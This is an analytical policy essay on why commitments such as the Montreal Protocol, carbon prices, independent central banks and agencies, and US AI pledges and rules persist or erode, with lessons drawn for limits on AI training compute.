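DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. When two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. In the meantime it campaigned against restrictions. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the company's position changed.

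The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, which left American factories with more capacity than they needed. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for over a decade. DuPont's chemists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs were legal. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration had little interest in further limits.

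In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont officials began to think strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. They preferred a worldwide limit because the American aerosol ban had helped their European rivals, who could keep selling. In September 1986 DuPont backed a global limit on emissions. It estimated that substitutes could be sold in volume in about five years if companies had an incentive to make them.

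DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two main CFCs. At five times the price, selling only 40 percent of the old volume would double revenue. The substitutes were also hard to make, so DuPont would have fewer competitors. Customers could accept the higher price because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

DuPont still opposed deep cuts in CFCs in early March 1988, when its chairman said the evidence did not justify them. Three weeks later, after scientists reported ozone losses over populated parts of the United States and Europe, the company called for a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. CFCs brought in $600 million a year, only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue.

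People still disagree about whether the substitutes made the Montreal Protocol possible or resulted from it. Dialogue Earth emphasises that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared the number of patents mentioning any of 14 candidate substitutes with the number on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. She estimates that the protocol increased patents on the substitutes by about 400 percent, or by 135 percent using a different method. Patents rose gradually after governments signed, but they should have jumped immediately if companies had been hiding finished products.

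Both accounts are partly right. DuPont knew which molecules to try, but companies still had to test them for toxicity, build factories and redesign equipment. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that officials in March 1988 thought refrigeration substitutes were at least five years away. Nobody had a good reason to pay for that work until a limit made CFCs scarce. The negotiators only needed companies to have plausible candidates for substitutes.

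DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies switched to cleaning with water. An AI company that supports a limit in the hope of shaping it would run similar risks.

### Trade bans, payments and faster cuts

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required its members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. It also provided for trade bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and possible bans on products made with CFCs, such as electronics. A country that rejected the limits on one chemical counted as a non-member for trade in that chemical. A new government that left the protocol would therefore have closed foreign markets to some of its country's exporters. Dugoua argues that these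 trade terms made the agreement economically binding.

Poorer countries had caused little of the damage and did not want to pay for expensive substitutes. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to create a fund to cover the added cost of switching. Part of the money went to a new factory in China making HFC-134a, according to C2ES (2015), so the payments also created a company that gained from the new rules. In November 2026 governments were negotiating the next three years of funding, which experts estimated at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

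The members can also tighten limits without a new treaty. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and the members may then speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list. They decide by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. Six months after official notice, the decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. A member that objects can avoid the new limits only by leaving the whole protocol, which takes a year. Adding a chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

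Governments have used this adjustment procedure at seven meetings since 1990. The original 50 percent cut became a full phase-out for richer countries by 1996. Dugoua argues that each binding step led companies to innovate, which made the next step cheaper and easier to agree on.

The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. Two years later, Congress wrote the protocol's cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals into the Clean Air Act, so a president who left the protocol would still have had to enforce them. The act also requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up the US schedule if the protocol's schedule gets faster.

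Congress came closest to reversing the phase-out in 1995, when House Republicans introduced bills to repeal or delay it. By then manufacturers had spent heavily on substitutes, and their trade group opposed the bills, which failed.

### The Kigali Amendment under Trump

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not harm ozone, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In Kigali in 2016, members of the protocol agreed to an amendment that limits HFCs as well. Most richer countries must cut consumption by 40 percent by 2024, 70 percent by 2029 and 85 percent by 2036. Again, some large producers had newer chemicals to sell, and Honeywell and Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business, supported the amendment.

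Trump's first administration never sent the Kigali Amendment to the Senate. But in December 2020 Trump signed a large spending bill that included the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires the same 85 percent cut as the amendment. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022, under Biden, by 69 votes to 27, but the AIM Act does not depend on it.

Trump's second administration has stayed in the Montreal Protocol, which was not among the 66 bodies it decided to leave in January 2026, but it has loosened the rules for some equipment. Under the EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), issued in May, new supermarket systems may use refrigerants with up to 1,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide until 2032. The previous limit was 150 or 300 times, depending on the system. The EPA expects the changes to save $976 million by 2050 and says it is still meeting all its obligations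 under the AIM Act.

The EPA's delay of its limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) drew a backlash from American companies (Chemnick 2026, *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda*). Industry groups sued, arguing that the delay hurt manufacturers who had invested to comply (Cheuk 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Eighteen Democratic-led states also sued (SEJ 2026, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*). But one manufacturer, Alta Refrigeration, sued because it wanted a bigger rollback (McKenna 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

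The companies that had invested in new refrigerants did not prevent this erosion. The statute probably limited it, because the EPA could change its own equipment rules but not the national cut in HFCs that Congress had set. Loosening those rules raises demand for HFCs while the permitted supply continues to fall. HARDI, a trade association of equipment distributors, warns in *EPA Publishes Changes to Technology Transitions Rule Including Warning of Future Restrictions* (2026) that this will probably lead to new restrictions later.

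Elsewhere, the Kigali Amendment is working fairly well. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all of the amendment's members have met their first targets and that global HFC production peaked in 2023.

### Climate agreements that were cheap to leave

The main climate agreements have no trade bans like those in the Montreal Protocol. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target, and a country that misses it or leaves faces no set penalty.

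The Paris Agreement's exit terms delayed Trump's first withdrawal. No country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, one day after the election that Trump lost. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was out for only 107 days. By 2025 the three-year bar had passed, so Trump's second withdrawal took only the year's notice.

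The United States decided in January 2026 to leave the UN climate convention but remains a member until late February 2027. American exporters have little reason to resist the exit, because the European Union's carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, which began in 2026, applies whether or not the exporting country belongs to the convention.

The Kyoto Protocol required a country that missed its emissions target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent, but this penalty applied only to countries that stayed in the protocol. Canada ratified it in 2002 under a Liberal government and promised to cut emissions to an average of 6 percent below their 1990 level in 2008–2012. By 2009, emissions were about 17 percent above the 1990 level. The Conservative government elected in 2006 gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and the exit took effect just before the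 target period ended. The environment minister said that leaving would save the country from buying C$14 billion of emission credits abroad.

In 2007, Canada's opposition parties passed a law requiring the Conservative government to meet the Kyoto target. The government did not comply, and the courts declined to enforce the law. The Conservatives repealed it in 2012, after winning a majority.

### Carbon prices and the people who paid them

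Carbon prices have no foreign partners to help defend them, so they depend on domestic support. Left or centre-left governments introduced them in Australia and Canada, and conservative opponents in both countries campaigned to "axe the tax".

| | Australia's carbon price | Canada's consumer charge | Canada's industrial price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | About 350 large emitters, which passed much of it on | Households and small businesses | Large industrial plants, for emissions above a set standard |
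| What voters noticed | Higher electricity bills | An extra charge on petrol and heating | Very little |
| What repeal would take away | Very little | A quarterly rebate | Credits that cleaner plants can sell |
| Result | Repealed in 2014 | Ended in 2025 | Still in force |

Julia Gillard, Australia's Labor prime minister, promised before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax. Her government's carbon price began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne, when electricity was already getting more expensive for other reasons. The government compensated households with tax cuts and higher pensions. But Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, promised to abolish the price and keep most of this compensation, so households had little to lose from repeal. Companies also had little to lose, because they could not save permits for later years while the price was fixed and so held no stock that repeal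 would make worthless.

Abbott won the 2013 election, and the carbon price ended the following July. He also tried to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that lends to renewable energy projects, but the Senate blocked him. The bank earned money on its loans and had borrowers who wanted it to continue.

Canada tied its compensation directly to its carbon charge, which should have protected the charge better. In 2024 the charge added about 18 cents to a litre of petrol, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year in rebates. Yet *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) found that many Canadians underestimated their rebates. Drivers saw the charge whenever they filled up, while the rebate came at first as part of their tax refund and later as a payment four times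 a year.

The governing Liberals ended the consumer charge themselves because they risked losing the election to the Conservatives. Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as party leader and prime minister in March 2025, and on his first day he set the charge to zero from 1 April. He won the general election four weeks after the charge ended.

Carney kept the industrial price, which probably matters more for emissions than the consumer charge. The Canadian Climate Institute, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the industrial price would account for 20 to 48 percent of Canada's expected emission cuts by 2030, compared with 8 to 14 percent for the consumer charge. Plants that emit less than the standard earn credits they can sell, so some companies would lose money if the price ended. Even so, the industrial price has weakened. In Alberta, which runs its own version, so many credits were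 for sale in 2025 that they traded far below the official price.

The investment a policy attracts does not always save it. In 2022 the United States began offering large tax credits for clean energy, and much of the resulting investment went to districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote a letter defending the credits. That July, nearly all of them voted for President Trump's budget law, which ended the credits for electric cars within months and phased out those for wind and solar power early. Many credits for factories survived, though with new restrictions. Local investment helped protect some of the credits, but loyalty to the president mattered more to most of these members.

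### Trade penalties and compensation for AI

The ozone trade bans worked because countries wanted to sell refrigerators and electronics to one another. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside it. This would hurt most of those countries, because only a few countries make the chips or the machines that produce them. The threat would be weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. American developers would lose more if other countries stopped buying their AI services, but a government that wants AI for its own armed forces or laboratories does not need export customers.

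Compensation would also be harder to agree on. The ozone fund pays for measurable costs, such as converting a factory to another refrigerant. A country that gave up advanced AI would want payment for lost growth, which nobody can measure in advance. Cheap access to the members' permitted models might be a more realistic offer.

Governments could try to copy Canada's industrial credits by giving developers tradable permits for the computing power used in training. If developers could save the permits, they would have a reason to oppose repeal, because it would make their permits worthless. But the largest holders would be the companies that most wanted to train bigger models, and many would gladly give up their permits to be free to do so.

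### What an AI company could sell instead

The strongest argument that AI has a substitute is that customers buy completed work and do not care how much computing power went into training the model. Under a compute cap, developers could still sell their existing models, improve them with better data and algorithms, and make them cheaper, more reliable and better suited to particular jobs. A shared limit would also let every company spend less on the larger training runs it needs mainly to keep up with rivals.

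The ozone case also suggests that the substitute need not exist when a limit is adopted. DuPont could not sell a safer refrigerant while its rivals sold CFCs for a fraction of the price. An AI company faces the same problem if safer models take longer to build or perform worse. A binding limit on every company could create a market for safer models, which would give companies a reason to develop them. One candidate Finke discusses is AI with a mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements.

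The best argument against a safer substitute for current AI is that the same abilities may make it both dangerous and valuable. Chlorine made CFCs harmful, but chemists could remove it and still have a good refrigerant. The most serious AI risks come from a general ability to plan, write software and do research, which is also what customers pay for. A model without these abilities would be safer but much less valuable.

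The finances are also less favourable to a limit on AI than they were to the CFC phase-out. CFCs were a small, low-profit part of DuPont's business, and the company expected to earn more after the phase-out. The leading developers that specialise in AI depend on their models for nearly all their revenue, and their investors are paying for the more powerful models they expect later. Getting a limit lifted might be the most valuable thing these companies could work on. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would relax the limit, regardless of its purpose.

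A substitute can also create a need for new limits. HFCs protected the ozone layer but warmed the climate, so governments had to limit them too. More efficient training could likewise let developers build dangerous models while staying below a compute cap. Governments would then have to lower the cap, and developers would lose part of the business that had made the cap acceptable to them.

On balance, AI companies have a good substitute under a mild compute limit but a poor one under a strict limit. A cap near the size of today's largest training runs would leave them plenty to sell, and some might support it if it also applied to their rivals. Governments could start there and tighten the cap later, as they did with CFCs. But cutting CFCs became easier because the alternatives improved. Lowering a compute cap would become easier in the same way only if developers learned to make AI safer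 without making it much less useful, and nobody knows whether they can.

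## Domestic laws and agencies built to bind later governments

The limits on CFCs lasted partly because some companies profited from the limits. A government without such business support can try to protect a policy through law. It can give decisions to officials whom later governments cannot easily fire, or it can write long-term targets into statute and require ministers to explain any departure from expert advice.

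### Independent central banks

Politicians gain from low interest rates before an election, while the resulting inflation mostly comes afterwards. They therefore have a reason to break their promises of stable prices, a problem known as time inconsistency, and the standard remedy is an independent central bank. At the US Federal Reserve, the seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only "for cause", and Congress does not control the Fed's budget. One term ends every two years, so a president can count on filling only two seats in four years, though early resignations often open more.

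Many central banks also have one main goal, stable prices, and anyone can check the inflation figures. New Zealand adopted this model in 1989. A Labour-led government added employment as a second goal in 2018 and a National-led one removed it in 2023, but neither took back control of interest rates. In Britain, Labour gave the Bank of England control of rates in 1997 over Conservative objections, and the Conservatives kept the arrangement through 14 years in office.

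Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7 and 9 percent in Spain, Italy and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment were no worse in countries with independent banks. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the industrial ones. In developing countries, how often central bank governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better than legal independence did.

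It is less clear that central bank independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued that a financial sector opposed to inflation produces both, in which case the law depends on political support and cannot replace it. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in 2010 and still found an effect of independence on inflation after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

Presidents can also influence a central bank without firing anyone. Thomas Drechsel counted about 160 personal contacts between Richard Nixon and Federal Reserve officials, compared with 6 for Bill Clinton. Nixon wanted looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that pressure like Nixon's raises prices for years without increasing output.

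Turkey's central bank lost its independence more openly. A law passed during the 2001 financial crisis had protected it, but in 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained the power to appoint and dismiss governors by decree. He fired one in 2019, another in 2020 and a third in March 2021, two days after that governor raised the main interest rate to 19 percent. The next governor cut rates while prices were climbing, and official inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan partly restored the commitment he had broken by appointing officials who raised the rate from 8.5 to 50 percent.

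### The Supreme Court and the power to fire

For 90 years, Congress could give members of many American regulatory commissions similar protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court approved this in 1935, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court let this and similar firings take effect while the lawsuits continued.

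In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 case. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to fire anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises it by writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. Members of dozens of other commissions have probably lost their protection too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

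The Federal Reserve kept its protection. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day as the FTC ruling, let her stay while she fights the dismissal. The justices held, by five votes to four, that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. They also said "cause" must meet a substantial threshold, but did not define it.

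Four months later the two sides were still arguing over that chance to respond. The White House set up a committee, which Cook's lawyers called "demonstrably biased", to investigate her, according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). It scheduled a hearing for 14 December, but her lawyer said she would not attend on the terms offered, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). The law has kept her in office for more than a year, but the courts have yet to decide whether Trump had cause to fire her.

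The Court justified the exception by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses also shielded from presidents. But Congress let the First Bank's 20-year charter expire in 1811, and Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the Second Bank's in 1832. Jackson could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, but he did not need to remove any to end the bank.

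### What remains for an American AI regulator

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license advanced AI. Wilf-Townsend's *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that the FTC ruling rules out such a body if independence means protection from being fired. An AI regulator also seems unlikely to qualify for the Federal Reserve's exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for founding-era institutions that resemble the agency in question, and nothing from the 1790s resembles an AI regulator.

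Congress still has several options, but each leaves a later government a way around it:

| Design | Protection from the president | How a later government could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission that licenses or fines developers | Almost certainly none against firing | Fire the members |
| The same commission with a quorum or supermajority rule | The president's party cannot act alone | Leave seats empty so that the commission cannot act |
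| Body that only investigates and reports to Congress | Possibly strong; the Court left this open | Cut its funding or ignore its reports |
| Private auditors under a government licence | The president cannot fire them directly | Withdraw the licence or stop requiring audits |

A quorum rule requires a minimum number of members for a commission to act. The Bulwark published an argument that such rules could discourage firings, because a president who removes too many members can no longer use the agency. That would deter a president who wants to use an AI regulator against a disfavoured company, but one who wants no AI regulation would welcome the result. After Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of the year and could not decide cases.

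Bodies that inform Congress may have the strongest protection left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has worked for Congress since 1921, and its head serves a 15-year term that the president cannot cut short. Congress could place an AI testing office alongside it. But Congress can also close such bodies itself. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies, and the office closed in 1995 after Republicans won both houses and cut off its funding.

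In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman proposes that accredited private testers measure AI risks and report to the government's AI testing centre, while elected officials decide how to respond and keep the power to fine or stop developers. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI. His proposal might make dangerous test results harder to suppress, but a hostile administration could still ignore them, and it would also control accreditation.

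Private auditors also need protection from the companies they audit. Wilf-Townsend cites a study in Gujarat, India, where auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected systematically underreported pollution. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An American AI law could copy those terms, but they would have to be in the statute itself, since a later administration could rewrite anything left to the agency.

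### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 protects targets rather than officials. The government must set a legal limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about 12 years before the period begins. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limits and reports on progress every year. Ministers can reject a recommended limit if they publish their reasons, and they must respond to the progress reports. A government that exceeds a budget must tell Parliament how it will compensate for the excess, but it pays no fine.

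Because of the long lead time, almost every government inherits budgets it did not choose. Both main parties accepted this at first. According to Carbon Brief, 465 MPs voted for the act, including 131 Conservatives, and five voted against. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, had pressed the Labour government to legislate. He was using climate policy to improve his party's image, according to the Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025).

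The act constrained Cameron once he was prime minister. In 2011 his Treasury objected to the proposed budget for 2023–2027, and he accepted it only on condition that it be reviewed in 2014. But the act allows a government to change a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly. The committee advised that they had not, and the budget stayed the same. In 2022 judges ruled that Boris Johnson's plan for meeting the budgets lacked the detail the act required, and in 2024 they found Rishi Sunak's replacement unlawful too. Both times, ministers had to write a new plan.

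Ministers could still weaken the policies needed to meet the carbon budgets. In 2023 Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035 without changing the budgets. Britain met its first three budgets, which ran to 2022, though the 2008 recession and the pandemic made that easier.

Theresa May's Conservative government strengthened the Climate Change Act in 2019, raising the 2050 target from an 80 percent cut in emissions to net zero. On 2 October 2025 her party, now in opposition under Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) says the act is "forcing Ministers to adopt policies which are making people poorer". Coming from an opponent, this is good evidence that the act did bind ministers. May said the pledge "upends 17 years of consensus", according to Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash*.

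An ordinary majority in Parliament could repeal the act, and the next election is due by August 2029. Labour's Andy Burnham, now prime minister, says he is determined to reach net zero by 2050 (Dennis, 2026, *Andy Burnham reaffirms commitment to 2050 net zero target*). But *Cop out?* (Paul, 2026) found that worries about the cost of living had pushed climate down the list of priorities for voters and many politicians.

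The duty to explain would transfer to AI quite easily. A law could require ministers to publish an expert committee's assessment of new models and respond to it within a few months. The carbon budgets would be much harder to copy. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2040 will warm the planet roughly as much as a tonne does now, but nobody can say what a given amount of computing power will produce by then. An AI limit set 12 years ahead would almost certainly need changing, and each change would give a new government a chance to weaken it.

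### What happens to American reforms and agencies

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms that took benefits from organised groups for the sake of the general public, as a limit on AI would. He found that passing a law did little to ensure that a reform lasted. Its survival depended largely on whether it broke up the old political arrangements and led people to invest in the new ones.

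The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and closed loopholes, but the same congressional committees still wrote tax law and the same lobbyists still visited them. By 2005 Congress had made more than 14,000 changes to the tax code, many of which created new tax breaks. A 1996 farm law fared worse. It was supposed to gradually end farmers' reliance on subsidies, but when crop prices fell Congress voted emergency payments, and direct payments passed $20 billion in 2000. In 2002 Congress brought back subsidies tied to prices.

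Airline deregulation lasted much better. Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes in 1978 and abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had controlled both, at the end of 1984. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, new companies entered the market and some old ones went bankrupt. Restoring the old system would have meant recreating the agency and persuading an industry that had reorganized without it to accept it again.

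Patashnik also counted the 1990 acid rain programme as a success. It capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and gave their owners tradable allowances that, unlike the permits under Australia's carbon price, they could save. Emissions roughly halved by 2008. Court rulings and new regulations then made the allowances nearly useless, and their price fell from over $1,000 in 2005 to under a dollar in 2012. Emissions kept falling under the newer rules, but an AI developer that was offered valuable permits for accepting a limit would have reason to wonder how long the permits would keep their value.

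AI deregulation may be easier to entrench than AI regulation. Airlines expanded after they were deregulated, which made the old rules harder to restore. Lifting a compute cap would lead to similar investment in larger data centres and models, whereas imposing a cap would create fewer defenders of the policy.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 percent of the US agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. He identified political turnover as one of the main causes, so a new agency is particularly at risk once its opponents take power.

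In later work, Lewis found that agencies with more insulation from the president lasted longer. Insulation may explain only part of this, since an agency whose creation required votes from both parties might have been both better insulated and better liked. His data also come from a period when courts enforced limits on firing commissioners, though other kinds of insulation, such as a statute that spells out an agency's duties, remain available. These figures probably overstate how often the commitment behind an agency survives, because an agency can outlive its original purpose.

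### The pause on gain-of-function research

The American limits on gain-of-function research are a close parallel to an AI research limit made by executive action. This research gives a pathogen new abilities, and the dangerous experiments can make it deadlier or help it spread. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. After a series of accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let 10 resume.

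The pause ended in December 2017, under Trump, mainly because officials had always meant it to last only until they had a new way to review risky proposals, rather than because the government had changed. Obama's science office published guidance for those reviews eleven days before he left office, and Trump's health department adopted a review process and lifted the pause. The pause in effect had a relaxation condition (a test that loosens a limit once met), which was that a review process exist. That process examined only a handful of projects in its first five years.

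The limit returned under Republicans, the party that had lifted it. Support for restrictions had grown among them because many suspected that risky research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader review policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they did. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, and some scientists objected that their work posed little danger. The deadline passed in September without a new policy.

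One president could likewise relax an executive limit on AI research, and a later one could restore it after a disaster. But if a developer had already released a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the government could not recall the copies by imposing a new limit.

A funding pause would also affect much less AI research than virus research, because private investors pay for the largest AI models. The federal government funds a large share of American virus research, so it can stop many experiments by withholding money. In his 2025 order, Trump addressed privately funded pathogen research only by asking officials for a plan, and for proposed legislation if their existing powers fell short.

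## The record of AI commitments in the United States, 2023 to 2026

American supervision of advanced AI has followed much the same course as the limits on virus research, but faster. Donald Trump ended the main federal rules in January 2025 and began to rebuild some of them sixteen months later. Because he did both, a change of government explains only why the rules ended.

| Commitment | Legal form | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
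|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges to the White House | Political commitment | July 2023 | No formal end; largely dormant |
| Reports on the largest training runs | Executive order | October 2023 | Ended January 2025 |
| Public testing centre | Office in the Commerce Department | November 2023 | Two new names and a narrower mission |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Agency rules under a 2018 statute | October 2022 | In force, but looser |
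| Government access before release | Executive order and an unpublished framework | June 2026 | Stricter in practice than on paper |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Political commitment | September 2026 | First deadlines on 31 December |
| California's frontier AI law | State statute | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's frontier AI law | State statute | December 2025 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

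### The 2023 pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight promises to Joe Biden's White House. The promises included testing new models for dangerous abilities before release, guarding unreleased model weights against theft and publishing what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

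The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any on the market at the time.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security would also score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. They also cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether companies tried less hard after Biden left office.

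Trump had no pledges to revoke because AI companies had made them, not the government. No company seems to have formally withdrawn its pledges, but they gradually stopped mattering much.

### What the revocation ended

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) had more force. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry, to make developers report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe how they protected the model and share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for these reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office, so the reporting duty ended as soon as Trump revoked the order. A finished rule would probably have taken longer to undo.

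Much of the order's other work was done before it was revoked. By July 2024, according to the White House, agencies had completed every task due in the first 270 days. Many of these tasks produced guidance, studies or new staff, and revoking the order did not erase the completed studies. In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced Biden's rules on agencies' own use of AI, but it kept the requirements for chief AI officers and for extra checks on high-stakes uses.

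### The testing centre

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff test major new models before and after release. That October, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including several leading developers, asked Congress to establish the institute in law. Congress did not do so before Biden left office.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 assigned it to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, and that September OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with it. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observed that the administration had narrowed the work to cybersecurity and alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), where failures could threaten national security. The work no longer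 covered bias and misinformation, which had mattered to Biden's officials.

In 2026 the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the new Congress will ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence. The centre's access to companies' models has lasted better than its original purpose. The companies were willing to give that access, and officials of both parties wanted it.

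### Chip controls

Limits on selling advanced chips to China are the oldest American AI commitment still in force. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, built versions for China that fell just under the limits. The limits continued a policy from Trump's first term that restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

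In its last week in office, Biden's administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

The Trump administration first tightened and then loosened the limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for Chinese customers. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government got 25 percent, but he kept the ban on the newest chips.

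Agency rules are usually slow to change, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the normal public procedure. This let Biden tighten chip export controls quickly and Trump loosen them just as quickly. The statute protected the government's power to restrict chip exports, but not any particular restriction.

The purpose of AI export policy also changed. Werbach describes an administration more interested in spreading American AI infrastructure, even to Chinese users, than in holding China back. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that the government's programme for promoting AI exports could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Democrats in Congress are already investigating the chip sales to China, according to WilmerHale, and will have much more power to do so in January.

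### Supervision returns

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave access only to a small group of partners. The treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. By early May the White House was considering an order on testing models before release (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

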